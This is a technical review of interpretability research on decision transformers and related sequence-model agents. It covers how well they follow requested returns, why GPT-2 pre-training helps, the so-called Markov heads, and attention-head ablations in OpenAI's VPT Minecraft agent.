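Chen and colleagues varied the target return over a wide range and plotted the average return the agent obtained. They described the two as highly correlated on every task, with an almost perfect match on Pong and on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Walker. On Seaquest, a submarine game, they reported that the agent could follow some requests for returns higher than any in its recordings. The highest recorded return was low by human standards, since the agent scored 2.5 on a scale where a professional player scores 100.

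A high correlation between requested and obtained returns is a weaker property than return alignment. If an agent obtained 60 when asked for 0 and 70 when asked for 100, and its return rose linearly in between, the correlation would be 1 even though the request made little difference.

Chen and colleagues also compared decision transformers with behavioural cloning. For Atari, they trained the same network without the RTG. The score fell from 267.5 to 138.9 on Breakout and from 106.1 to 85.2 on Pong, but rose slightly on Qbert, from 15.4 to 17.3. Breakout scores varied widely between training runs, so only the direction of the change in that game is informative.

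On the robot tasks, the RTG was most useful when the recordings mixed good and bad play. D4RL's "medium" data come from one policy with about a third of an expert's score, and its "medium-replay" data contain what an agent experienced while training up to that level. On HalfCheetah's medium data, the decision transformer scored 42.6 and behavior cloning scored 43.1. On the medium-replay data, the decision transformer scored 36.6 and behavior cloning scored 4.3.

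### Little attention to the return

Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, measured the gap between target and obtained return directly. For each dataset, they took seven equally spaced targets from the bottom 5 per cent of recorded returns to the top 5 per cent. They rescaled this range to 0–100 and averaged the absolute error over the targets.

A network that ignored the request would do best on this measure by obtaining 50 every time. Its errors would be 50, 33.3, 16.7, 0, 16.7, 33.3 and 50, for an average of 28.6. The decision transformer's errors on the robots ranged from 7.2 for HalfCheetah's medium-replay data to 37.3 for medium data from Ant, a four-legged robot.

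Tanaka and colleagues looked for the cause in a network trained on Ant's medium-replay data, where the error was 23.2. They describe its obtained return as constant whatever the target, but that can't be exactly right, because a constant return would give an error of at least 28.6. If the relation were linear, the obtained return must have risen by at least 19 points as the target rose by 100, which is still a poor response. The RTG fell almost linearly during the episode and ended far below zero, so the agent collected much more than the target and did not slow down once it had collected enough.

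Tanaka and colleagues then averaged the first layer's attention from the latest state token, where the network predicts the action. Most of it went to state tokens and little to return-to-go tokens. They inferred that information about the return is almost lost on its way through the network, and that this is why the agent's actions barely depend on it.

### A separate pathway for the return

The Return-Aligned Decision Transformer (RADT) removes the competition for attention between the return and the states and actions. Its self-attention covers only states and actions, and two added components bring in the return.

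The first, the Sequence Return Aligner, is an attention step in which state and action tokens can read only from RTG tokens. For token $i$ it computes

$$z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, W_V R_j$$

where $R_j$ is the embedded RTG of step $j$ and the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ sum to 1 over the RTGs alone. The network adds $(1 + \lambda_i) \odot z_i$ to the token. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication feature by feature, and $\lambda_i$ is a learned scale that depends on both $z_i$ and the token.

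The Stepwise Return Aligner uses only the RTG from the same time step. It takes the place of layer normalisation and turns a token $x_j$ into

$$(1 + \gamma(R_j)) \odot \text{LayerNorm}(x_j) + \beta(R_j)$$

Two small networks compute $\gamma$ and $\beta$ from the RTG, so a feature such as "front leg on the ground" can have more influence at one RTG value than at another.

In their results, Tanaka and colleagues report that this design cut the error by 44.6 per cent on the robots and 65.5 per cent on Atari, but their introduction gives 54.9 and 34.4 per cent. The errors for individual tasks support the first pair, and the second pair is close to the share of the error that remained. Over three-quarters of the total Atari reduction comes from Qbert, where the decision transformer's error was 184.1, with a standard error of 137.

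The gain on the robots shrinks as the recordings become more uniform.

| Recordings | Decision transformer, mean error | RADT, mean error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-replay | 12.7 | 3.4 | 73% |
| Medium-expert | 17.3 | 8.9 | 48% |
| Medium | 28.5 | 20.0 | 30% |

On HalfCheetah's medium data, the error barely fell, from 36.9 to 36.3. Tanaka and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's extremely uneven distribution of returns. That explanation is reasonable, but it means that insufficient attention to the return was not the only problem, because RADT always uses the return and still failed to follow it here.

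One of their ablations is more damaging to the attention explanation. They removed the stepwise component and the learned scale, leaving a network with a dedicated attention step that reads only RTG tokens and adds the result to the state and action tokens. On medium-replay data, this network's error was still 74 per cent of the decision transformer's for Ant, 85 per cent for HalfCheetah, 87 per cent for Walker and 99 per cent for Hopper. With the stepwise component but no attention step, the error was much lower, at 19, 28, 56 and 59 per cent respectively.

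So giving the return a full share of attention achieved little until the network also had a good way to combine it with the state. The ideal policy must combine the two because the same requested return calls for different actions in different states. In the reduced network, attention can only choose among RTGs, which are often similar numbers, so the vector it adds may depend very little on the state. The comparison is imperfect because an ordinary decision transformer can vary the weight on the RTG with the state, as Bloom's one-layer agent did, and the reduced network cannot.

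### Why older returns are redundant

The stepwise component works well with a single RTG per token. Wang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this. Applied repeatedly, the subtraction rule gives, for any earlier step $j$,

$$R_j = R_t + r_j + r_{j+1} + \dots + r_{t-1}$$

The latest RTG and the past rewards therefore determine the whole RTG sequence, and subtracting each RTG from the one before it recovers the rewards. The RTGs 7, 8 and 9 from the earlier gridworld example contain the same information as a latest RTG of 9 and two past rewards of −1.

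Past rewards say nothing about the future unless they reveal something about the present state. In a standard decision problem with hidden states, an agent can summarise its history in a belief, $b_t(s)$, the probability that the hidden state is $s$. After action $a_t$ and observation $o_t$, it updates the belief by

$$b_{t+1}(s') \propto O(o_t \mid s', a_t)\sum_s T(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s)$$

where $T$ gives the probability of moving between states and $O$ the probability of each observation. Rewards do not appear in the formula. Wang and colleagues conclude that the policy needs only the latest RTG, along with the observations and actions:

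$$\pi(a_t \mid R_{\le t}, o_{\le t}, a_{<t}) = \pi(a_t \mid R_t, o_{\le t}, a_{<t})$$

The conclusion fails if rewards carry information that observations do not. For example, an agent might face a blank screen with two buttons. One button gives a reward of 1 at every press and the other gives none, but the rewarded button differs between episodes. Each episode has three presses, and the agent has just pressed left.

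| RTG before the press | RTG now | What happened | Best next press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | left paid 1 | left |
| 2 | 2 | left paid nothing | right |

The observation, the last action and the latest RTG are the same in both rows. If the recorded agent pressed buttons at random, a network given only the latest RTG could do no better than chance, while a network given the earlier RTG could select the correct button. Wang and colleagues accept that rewards matter in such problems but would include them in the observation instead of giving the returns their own tokens.

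The argument has a second gap, because a belief is sufficient for choosing the best action, but the network is trained to predict the recorded action. If the recorded agents reacted to their own rewards, past rewards would help predict their next actions, even when a perfect player could ignore those rewards.

Wang and colleagues' design, the Decoupled Decision Transformer, applies the argument literally. With RTGs kept out of the token sequence, the transformer's input shrinks from $3K$ tokens to $2K$, and a single linear layer computes from the latest RTG how to rescale and shift the final output, $h$, much as RADT's stepwise component does. If $u$ and $v$ are that layer's weights, raising the request from $R$ to $R'$ changes the result by

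$$(R' - R)\,(u \odot \text{LayerNorm}(h) + v)$$

A researcher could therefore write down exactly how the return changes the vector that the final action network receives. The original design has no single place where this can be done.

Across nine D4RL datasets, the average score rose from 75.0 to 82.6, and nearly half of the total gain came from Hopper's medium data. To explain the improvement, Wang and colleagues averaged attention over the first 1,000 steps of play on Hopper and HalfCheetah. The original network spread its attention across its context, while the new one concentrated on recent tokens. Because the current state is enough to choose an action in these environments, they suggest that redundant return-to-go tokens had been interfering with attention.

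Their control experiment does not support this explanation. They kept the original design but masked every RTG except the latest. If the older RTGs were hurting performance, this should have raised scores about as much as the new design did. Instead, scores changed by between −0.7 and +1.5 points, compared with gains of 0.5 to 31.1 for the new design. The older RTGs thus seem redundant but mostly harmless. Most of the benefit probably comes from the new way of applying the latest RTG, or from removing RTG tokens from the transformer.

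All three versions scored 0.93 on the simplified 2048 puzzle. Wang and colleagues measured scores but not return alignment, so it is unclear whether their network follows a request for mediocre play any better than the original does.

### Two results on HalfCheetah

Chen and colleagues found an almost perfect match between requested and achieved returns on some robots, including HalfCheetah, but Yang and Zhang found "almost no sensitivity" to the requested return on HalfCheetah. Differences in the datasets and the ranges of target returns account for much of the conflict.

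Chen and colleagues' plots used medium-replay data, which contain many levels of skill. Tanaka and colleagues measured an error of 7.2 on the same kind of data, which confirms that a decision transformer can follow requests there if those requests are common in the recordings. On medium data the error was 36.9, higher than that of a network that always obtained 50.

Yang and Zhang requested a much wider range of returns for every HalfCheetah dataset, from −280 to 12,135 in steps of 100, which corresponds to 0 to 100 on the D4RL scale. A decision transformer trained on medium data scores at most 42.6, a return of about 5,000, so more than half of the requests were higher than anything it achieves. They measured error as the root mean square (RMS) difference between requested and obtained scores.

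Two calculations help to interpret it, both assuming that requests are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A network that always scores $c$ has an RMS error of $\sqrt{100^2/12 + (c-50)^2}$. A network that matches every request up to $c$, and scores $c$ on any higher request, has an RMS error of $\sqrt{(100-c)^3/300}$. The last two columns of the table use the decision transformer's benchmark score on each dataset as $c$.

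| HalfCheetah recordings | Best score | RMS error found | Expected if it ignores requests | Expected if it follows them up to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-replay | 36.6 | 30.9 | 31.8 | 29.1 |
| Medium | 42.6 | 29.2 | 29.8 | 25.1 |
| Medium-expert | 86.8 | 19.8 | 46.8 | 2.8 |

The medium result is consistent with a network that ignores the return. The medium-replay result lies between two predictions too close together to distinguish, so it doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues. The medium-expert result rules out a constant policy, since even one that always scored 50 would have an error of about 29.

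A cruder kind of control would explain the medium-expert figure. If the network had only two ways of running, scoring 42.6 and 86.8, and switched between them at the midpoint, its error would be about 18.4, close to the 19.8 that Yang and Zhang found. These would resemble the distinct modes in Bloom's obstacle-avoiding agent, and the recordings do come from two policies. Plotting the scores of individual episodes would show whether they form two clusters.

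The ceiling matters because imitation gives the network no example of play better than the recordings. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient*, using a one-state environment where an action $a$ earns $1 - a^2$. They removed all actions between −0.5 and 0.5 from the data, so the best recorded reward was just under 0.75. A decision transformer struggled to find the missing actions near zero, and replacing the user's RTG with a predicted one did not solve the problem. Methods that followed the slope of a learned value estimate found those actions.

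Yang and Zhang's own method, Q-ALIGN DT, also uses a critic. During training, it shifts all the RTGs in the context by a random amount $\delta$ and compares the critic's values for the actions predicted with and without the shift. If the higher RTGs produce the lower-valued action, the loss adds a penalty equal to the difference in value. The method trains the critic alongside the policy, using actions that the policy chooses under raised RTGs.

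On HalfCheetah's medium data, Q-ALIGN DT scored 65.3 and had an alignment error of 12.4. An agent that followed requests perfectly up to a ceiling of 65.3 would have an error of 11.8, so Q-ALIGN DT seems to follow them almost as well as its ceiling allows. Part of its improvement over the decision transformer comes from having a higher ceiling. On medium-expert data, its error was only 1.2. When Yang and Zhang trained Q-ALIGN DT on that dataset, requesting higher RTGs made the robot run faster, which makes sense because the reward is forward speed minus a penalty for effort.

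A network with the same types of input can therefore learn to base its actions on the return over a wide range, but this one needed guidance from a critic during training.

The wide range also changes the results for RADT. On HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, where Tanaka and colleagues found an error of 1.8 on their measure, Yang and Zhang found an RMS error of 50.2, compared with 30.9 for the decision transformer. An error of 50.2 is far worse than a network would get by following requests up to a ceiling, so RADT must have performed poorly on many of the high requests. A network that depends strongly on the return may be more vulnerable to returns it has never seen. This was the worst case, and RADT's average error over nine datasets was still slightly lower than the decision transformer's, at 18.6 against 21.4.

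### From attention to influence

Based on attention maps, Tanaka and colleagues thought that RTG tokens received too little attention, while Wang and colleagues thought that the tokens interfered with attention to recent states. Neither group's map shows how much the return affects the action.

A token with a small attention weight can still affect the chosen action if its OV output is large. Suppose the RTG token has a weight of only 0.05, and that at full attention the OV circuit would contribute −40 to a logit difference under a low request and +40 under a high one. At the actual weight, the contribution moves from −2 to +2, which is enough to reverse a close decision. The state tokens may have the other 0.95 of the attention, but in the first layer their contents are the same under both requests, so they contribute nothing to the change if the weights stay fixed.

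Low RTG influence would also not prove that the architecture is at fault, because using the RTG barely reduces the loss when the history already reveals the action. For example, if a fast gait appears only in episodes with high returns, the state already predicts the return. At run time, a user may request a return that conflicts with the gait, but the recordings contain few examples of such conflicts.

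Some evidence suggests that history has this role. When Chen and colleagues reduced the context to one time step, the Breakout score fell from 267.5 to 73.9 and the Pong score from 106.1 to 2.5. They suggest that a longer history helps the network identify which policy produced the actions. If so, the RTG should matter most in the first few steps, before the agent has a history, and an attention map averaged over whole episodes could hide this.

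First-layer maps also omit what happens in later layers. A state token can pick up information about the return in the first layer and pass it on in the second, but the second layer's map would show only attention to a state. In Q-ALIGN DT, information is mixed even before attention is computed, because a convolution combines each token's queries, keys and values with those of the five tokens before it. Attention to a state token therefore includes some information from preceding RTGs. Removing the convolution raised the average error on medium data from 9.2 to 14.2. In decision transformers that start from a language model, attention may also reflect the language model's training.

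A direct test would hold the observations and actions fixed, change the RTG and measure the change in the predicted action. Shifting every RTG in the context by the same amount is best, since changing only the latest one would imply that the agent had just received an unusual reward. Running the test at different points in an episode would show whether the RTG loses influence as the history grows. Pairing the history of a slow run with the RTG of a fast one, and the reverse, would show whether the predicted action matches the history or the RTG when they conflict.

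Blocking attention from the latest state token to the RTG tokens, first in one layer and then in all of them, would test Tanaka and colleagues' explanation more specifically. If blocking the first layer alone removed the response to the requested return, the small attention weights in their map would matter a great deal. If the response survived until every layer was blocked, the information must have another route. Activation patching between a low and a high requested return, as Bloom did in MemoryDT, could then find the components on that route. Tanaka and colleagues and Wang and colleagues instead trained redesigned networks. Their results show that a different network can use the return better or score higher, but not what the original network does with the return.

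## Decision transformers that start from a language model

The agents in the earlier sections started training from random weights. Starting from a language model's weights can work better, even on tasks that involve no language. In *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Reid, Yamada and Gu (2022) built a decision transformer from the language model GPT-2 and trained it on D4RL's recordings of simulated robots. Its average score over nine datasets was 80.1, against 74.7 for the original decision transformer. It is puzzling that earlier training on web text helped, because the inputs were returns, joint angles and speeds.

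### What the agent keeps from GPT-2

The small version of GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Reid and colleagues kept these layers and started from their existing weights. They replaced the word embeddings with linear maps that turn RTGs, states and actions into vectors, and the output map with one that produces an action instead of word probabilities. Training on the recordings adjusts all the weights, old and new. One additional loss pulls the new input vectors towards word embeddings, and another continues to train the network on text. Both fade out over the first 5,000 steps.

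A network as small as the original decision transformer, with three layers and one head per layer, averaged 78.3 after six hours of pre-training on Wikipedia, so GPT-2's size doesn't explain the gain. The small network also learned the robot tasks faster, taking 43 minutes on one Walker dataset, compared with over three hours for the original. But pre-training can also make performance much worse. ImageGPT, which has a GPT-2-style architecture and was pre-trained on pixels, averaged only 3.7.

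Performance also depends on how the language model is adapted. In *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2023) froze GPT-2's weights and trained only small corrections to them, amounting to 0.7 per cent of the transformer's parameters, and used small MLPs for the new input and output maps. On three datasets with sparse rewards, their agent scored an average of 47.9, compared with 36.5 for the ordinary decision transformer and 23.8 for the method of Reid and colleagues.

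### An earlier account: information that replaces context

Takagi (2022), in *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality*, looked inside the network for the source of pre-training's benefit, comparing agents built from GPT-2 and ImageGPT with one that had GPT-2's architecture but random starting weights.

One comparison used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two sets of activations arrange the same inputs. If $X$ and $Y$ hold a layer's centred activations before and after fine-tuning, with one row per input, then

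$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A value of 1 means that the arrangement is the same up to rotation and scale. The GPT-2 agent's values were low in almost every layer, and generally lower than those of the randomly initialised agent. GPT-2's representations therefore did not survive fine-tuning, even though most of its weights barely moved. Takagi points out that changes in the early layers can spread through the residual stream to all the later ones.

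Takagi also estimated mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The randomly initialised agent's activations carried more information than the GPT-2 agent's about both the input and the recorded action. Takagi concluded that GPT-2's advantage does not come from encoding the data better. The estimates are rough because each came from a neural network fitted to only 100 samples of high-dimensional activations.

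The most striking result came from training the agents with a context of one time step. The scores are averages over two training runs on D4RL's medium data.

| Robot | GPT-2, 20 steps | Random start, 20 steps | GPT-2, 1 step | Random start, 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 79.5 | 67.7 | 81.3 | −0.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 48.4 | 48.6 | 47.9 | 49.2 |
| Walker | 71.2 | 71.0 | 71.2 | 35.6 |

With the full context, starting from GPT-2 helped only on Hopper. Without the context, the randomly initialised agent failed completely on Hopper, while the GPT-2 agent did as well as before. Takagi proposed that language training gives the network "context-like information" that it can use when the real context is missing. Putting any single pre-trained layer except the second into the random network also sped up learning. The second layer was also where GPT-2's average attention distance had changed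 most after four epochs of training.

This explanation has a problem. GPT-2's weights cannot contain what a hopping robot did three steps ago, so the GPT-2 agent's score of 81.3 must come from the current time step alone. The randomly initialised agent had the same input but failed to learn from it. Its average of 35.6 on Walker combines one run that scored about 69 with another that scored about 2, which looks more like unreliable training than missing information. Takagi also reports using one attention head, although GPT-2 has 12 per layer. Loading the weights that way would add the 12 heads' scores before the softmax, so the measured attention distances may not match GPT-2's.

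### Heads that read the latest token

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) offer a more specific explanation in *Unveiling Markov Heads in Pretrained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They attribute the behaviour of Shi and colleagues' design, which they call GPT2-DT, to Markov heads, which are attention heads that put extreme weight on the latest input token. When the network chooses an action, that token is the current state.

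The formal condition concerns the matrix $A = W_Q^\top W_K$ in the attention score $x_i^\top A x_j$. The head is a Markov head if every diagonal entry of $A$ is positive and

$$\frac{\text{mean of } |A_{kk}|}{\text{mean of } |A_{kl}|,\; k \ne l} > r$$

Zhao and colleagues set $r = 8$. To see why a strong diagonal makes a token read from itself, take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.1 \\ -0.1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

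whose ratio is 10. Let the latest token be $(1, 2)$ and the earlier one $(2, -1)$. The latest token's score with itself is 5, and its score with the earlier token is −0.5. A softmax gives the latest token 99.6 per cent of the attention.

The ratio alone does not guarantee this, because a softmax depends on differences between scores. Dividing $A$ by 100 leaves the ratio at 10 but reduces the share to 51 per cent. Zhao and colleagues derive a minimum for $r$ from the requirement that the latest token get at least half of the attention, but the derivation works only if the average off-diagonal entry is about 1, and they report entries of around 0.01. Their attention maps are therefore needed to show that the heads behave as described. The maps do show strong attention to the latest token, both before and after fine-tuning.

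### Does the pattern survive new embeddings and fine-tuning?

GPT2-DT receives new input vectors, so Zhao and colleagues had to explain why heads trained on words would behave the same way on robot states. They assume that all entries of the new vectors are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. For two different tokens, the positive and negative products then cancel on average. For a token paired with itself, the diagonal entries are multiplied by squares, which cannot cancel:

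$$\mathbb{E}[x_i^\top A x_j] = 0 \;\;(i \ne j), \qquad \mathbb{E}[x_i^\top A x_i] = \sum_k A_{kk} > 0$$

So a Markov head favours the latest token on average when the embeddings are random, as they are at the start of training. This result doesn't extend to trained embeddings, and its assumption that embeddings are independent is doubtful even at the start. Successive robot states are nearly identical, so the same linear map gives them nearly identical vectors, and the head should score them almost equally unless the time-step vectors separate them.

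A second theorem concerns fine-tuning. If each gradient is at most $B$ and the learning rate at most $\eta$, then $K$ training steps change any entry of $A$ by at most $K\eta B$. Zhao and colleagues report a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ and gradients of about $10^{-6}$. Over 100,000 steps, the total change would be at most

$$10^5 \times 10^{-4} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-5}$$

which is a thousandth of a typical off-diagonal entry. They conclude that fine-tuning can never turn a Markov head into another kind.

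That conclusion is too strong. The theorem covers only a limited number of steps, and any property defined by a strict inequality still holds after a small enough change. The numerical estimate also fits poorly with Adam, the optimiser named in the proof. Adam divides each gradient by its recent size, so a weight can move by roughly the learning rate at every step even when its gradient is tiny. A hundred such steps in the same direction would move the weight by 0.01.

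The measurements of 12 heads are better evidence. Heads 1, 5 and 10 met both conditions before and after fine-tuning. Heads 3 and 4 had positive diagonals before fine-tuning but not after, so fine-tuning can change the sign of some diagonal entries.

### Short and long horizons

Zhao and colleagues zeroed one head at a time and measured how much the predicted action changed. On Hopper's medium dataset, the three Markov heads had the largest effects. Unlike attention maps alone, this test can show that a head influences the action, but it does not show whether that influence is useful. The Markov heads also had large effects in PointMaze, where GPT2-DT performs badly.

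In PointMaze, the agent pushes a ball through a maze to a goal. It observes its position and the goal but not the walls, so Zhao and colleagues expect it to need its earlier path. They call this a long-term task. The robot tasks are short-term, because the latest state contains most of what the agent needs. In the robot tasks, an attention head fixed on the latest state would avoid diluting that state with older tokens, but in the maze it would ignore useful history.

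Their remedy, GPT2-DTMA, adds a mixture of attention. A small gate reads the current vector $x$ and assigns each head a weight:

$$y = \sum_i G_i(x)\,\text{Head}_i(x), \qquad G(x) = \text{softmax}(W_g x)$$

The Markov heads still attend to the latest token, but the gate can reduce their output. In the table, the robot scores are averages over the nine datasets Zhao and colleagues tested, and the maze figures are steps to the goal, so lower is better.

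| Agent | Robots, mean score | Medium maze, steps | Large maze, steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision transformer | 75.3 | 158.7 | 195.3 |
| Decision transformer with gate | 75.1 | 155.0 | 217.0 |
| GPT2-DT | 77.9 | 188.0 | 257.3 |
| GPT2-DTMA | 79.0 | 146.3 | 203.0 |
| Decision Convformer | 79.3 | 236.3 | 288.0 |
| CQL | 74.6 | 134.0 | 162.0 |

The gate removed most of GPT2-DT's disadvantage in the large maze and made it faster than the ordinary decision transformer in the medium one. It did not similarly help a decision transformer with random starting weights. Results from Decision Convformer also support the account of short and long horizons. This model replaces attention with a convolution over recent tokens, so it favors recent tokens without having Markov heads, and it too scores well on robot tasks but is slow in mazes.

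The learned gate weights are also consistent with this. An equal split across the 12 heads would give the three Markov heads a combined weight of 0.25. With a context of 20 time steps, their combined weight was 0.488 on Hopper and 0.310 in the large maze. With 50 steps, it fell to 0.167 in the maze.

The CQL row counts against the claim that the maze requires memory. CQL is a value-based method whose networks typically take one state at a time as input, and it was the fastest agent in both mazes. Each maze has a fixed layout, so a network can learn where the walls are during training and needs only its position and the goal at run time. Past positions may help a decision transformer imitate the recorded route without being needed to find a good one. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) makes a related criticism, that on sparse-reward tasks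 decision transformers often do no better than a basic MLP trained on selected trajectories.

### Are Markov heads the cause?

The best causal test uses GPT2-P, a version of GPT2-DTMA whose training loss penalises the gate weights of the three Markov heads. The penalty cut their combined weight on Hopper from 0.488 to 0.184. The average robot score fell from 79.0 to 75.8, close to the ordinary decision transformer's 75.3. This suggests that the trained agent benefits from the heads. But Zhao and colleagues did not penalise three other heads for comparison, so part of the drop might have come from suppressing heads that the network relies on, whether or not they were Markov heads.

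They also started decision transformers from the language model GPT-J and from the text half of CLIP, a model that matches captions to images. Neither had Markov heads, and their average scores on the robot tasks were 75.7 and 75.5, which is almost no gain. These models also differ from GPT-2 in many other ways, including their training data, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

A rival explanation is that pre-training simply makes the network easier to train. *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) replaced Wikipedia with meaningless symbols. In one version, each symbol was drawn at random with probabilities that depended on the previous symbol, and in another, the symbols were independent. The scores are averages over 12 robot datasets, with 20 training runs on each.

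| Pre-training | Mean score |
|---|---|
| None | 67.7 |
| Wikipedia | 69.9 |
| Independent symbols | 71.3 |
| Each symbol depends on the last | 73.6 |

Pre-training on independent symbols shouldn't teach a network to attend to the latest token, yet it produced more than half of the largest gain. Similar pre-training raised CQL's average from 78.0 to 84.9, even though CQL's networks have no attention heads. The study's suggested explanation is smoother optimisation, which would also fit Takagi's one-step result. The model in that test had only an RTG and a state as input, so a preference for recent tokens can hardly explain the 80-point difference on Hopper.

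Markov heads could still account for part of the benefit. Pre-training on sequences in which each symbol depended on the one before it, which encourages attention to the latest token, led to scores 2.3 points higher than pre-training on independent symbols. Most of that advantage disappeared when each symbol depended on the previous five. Shi and colleagues found that better language pre-training improved results and that shuffling the text made them worse. Their method freezes most of the pre-trained weights, so those weights may matter more than they do when later training can change all of them.

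There seems to be no published replication of the Markov-head results. To separate the two explanations more cleanly, a researcher could copy only the QK weights of heads 1, 5 and 10 into a randomly initialised network and, separately, randomise only those weights in GPT-2. If Markov heads cause the gain, the gain should appear in the first network and disappear from the second.

The work also does not show how these agents use the requested return. A Markov head at the state token attends mostly to that token, so it brings in little information about the RTG one position earlier, and other heads would have to supply it. Zhao and colleagues report scores and episode lengths, but not how behaviour changes with the target return. GPT-2's weights may therefore help the agent imitate good play without making it any better at matching the requested return.

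## A Minecraft agent trained on human video

OpenAI's Video PreTraining agent, VPT, plays Minecraft from the pixels on the screen. It is a sequence-model agent but not a decision transformer, because it learned by behavioural cloning and receives no return-to-go (RTG). The version researchers have examined has about 250 million parameters, compared with just over a million in MemoryDT. Two studies of its internals found an attention head that affects the decision to attack, though removing it barely changed how well the agent played. They also found a situation in which the agent kills a villager by punching him as if he were a tree.

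### From pixels to key presses

In Minecraft, players gather materials from a world of blocks and turn them into tools. Many videos of people playing are available online, but they don't record which keys the players pressed. For *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) therefore paid people to play while a program logged their keys and mouse. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a separate network to infer actions from video. This network could use later frames as well as earlier ones, which makes the task easier, and it got 90.6 per cent of key presses right on new recordings. It then labelled about 70,000 hours of online video, and VPT learned to predict those labels from only the current and earlier frames.

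VPT uses one token per time step, which represents the current frame. A convolutional network, which detects patterns in small patches of an image and combines them into larger ones, processes the frame at 128 by 128 pixels. Further layers compress the result into a single vector, which has 2,048 numbers in the version studied. Four transformer layers with 16 heads each then combine this vector with information from earlier frames. The memory covers 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds of play. VPT doesn't receive its own past actions as input, so it can infer them only from their visible effects.

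The main output is a single choice among combinations of buttons. There are three pairs of opposing keys, nine item slots, four other buttons and the option of moving the mouse, plus a separate option for opening the inventory:

$$3^3 \times 10 \times 2^4 \times 2 + 1 = 8641$$

One of VPT's outputs chooses among 8,641 button combinations (Baker and colleagues print 8,461), and another chooses among 121 mouse movements. Attack appears in 4,320 of the button combinations, so VPT has no single preference direction for attacking like the one Bloom used for moving forward over turning right.

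Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability in Action*, studied a version that Baker and colleagues had also fine-tuned by reinforcement learning. This training ran for about 1.4 million ten-minute episodes, with rewards for the items needed to make a diamond pickaxe. It added an output that estimates future reward, so the finished agent is partly an actor-critic network. During training, the coefficient on a penalty for departing from the imitation policy fell from 0.2 to about 0.03. A mechanism inside this agent could come from imitating people, from the rewards or from both.

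### A head linked to attacking

In the NeurIPS workshop paper *Mining the Diamond Miner*, Joseph, Zholus and colleagues (2023) looked for the parts of VPT responsible for mining diamonds and for earlier subtasks, such as collecting logs and making an iron pickaxe. They mean-ablated the attention heads one by one and compared the logits for attacking with those for other actions. Attacking matters throughout the task because the same button chops wood and mines stone. Ablating head 0.9 (layer 0, head 9) produced a significant logit difference, but the agent completed its tasks about as well as before.

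In Bloom's one-layer agent, by contrast, ablating a single head was enough to send the agent into an obstacle.

Jucys and colleagues arrived at head 0.9 by a finer method. They recorded 300 frames of play and ran VPT on them repeatedly, each time setting one of the 8,192 numbers that its heads output to zero. In the frame whose first-layer results they plot, the most influential numbers belonged to head 0.9. Their attention maps suggest that this head reads the previous frame except when the inventory menu is opening or closing.

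The name "attack head" is therefore doubtful. Collecting one log takes about 60 consecutive attack actions, and VPT has no record of its own key presses, so it may need the previous frame to detect whether it is in the middle of an attack. Head 0.9 could carry general information about the last moment, which matters most for an action that has to continue. One test would be to replace only the previous frame with one in which the agent's arm is still.

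### Why an ablation can change logits but not play

One explanation is redundancy, in which another head may also indicate that an attack is under way, or a backup head may take over when head 0.9 fails. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports similar compensation between whole attention layers of a language model. According to *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), such compensation is usually incomplete and leaves a small but noticeable logit difference. Incomplete compensation could account for the difference that Joseph and colleagues measured.

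It may also be that nothing compensated for the head, and the agent's probability of attacking was too high for the change to matter. When VPT faces a tree, that probability is often above 99.99 per cent. Suppose an ablation lowers the log-odds of attacking, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 2 in every situation.

| Attack probability before | After | Change in probability | Change in log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
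| 0.9999 | 0.9993 | −0.0006 | −0.0006 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | −0.38 | −1.43 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00001 | −0.0001 | −2.00 |

The same push to a logit changes an action's probability a lot when the agent is undecided and very little when it is certain. Jucys and colleagues found that their ablations had a meaningful effect only when VPT was uncertain whether to attack. They argue that the way probabilities depend on logits can't explain this, because log probabilities gave almost the same result. But log probability also hardly changes when the agent is almost certain to attack, as the top row shows. It makes the push easier to see only when attacking is very unlikely, and their log-probability plot did show some effect in that part of the episode. Plotting log-odds would show whether the ablations really do less when the agent is certain.

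VPT can also recover by correcting its actions as it plays. It acts 20 times a second, so if it wrongly releases the attack button it can press it again in the next frame. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) argues more generally that researchers have to judge interventions on such agents by letting them act and respond to the results. VPT makes a diamond pickaxe in about 2.5 per cent of episodes, so a study would need roughly 1,800 episodes with a head intact and 1,800 with it ablated to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the ablation halved this rate. At the 15 CPU minutes per episode that Jucys and colleagues report, testing one head would take about 900 CPU hours. Counting interrupted attacks instead of pickaxes would take far fewer episodes.

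To test whether head 0.9 is redundant or irrelevant, a researcher could ablate it together with other heads that read the previous frame. One candidate is head 1.9, which attends to the previous frame in one moment that Jucys and colleagues show. If the heads are redundant, ablating them together should do much more damage than the separate ablations would suggest. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen heads would provide a comparison, since a large enough ablation can disrupt almost any behavior. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) describes a suitable procedure for language models, which forces a chosen set of heads to attend equally to all visible tokens. This would remove head 0.9's preference for the previous frame but let the head keep writing to the residual stream.

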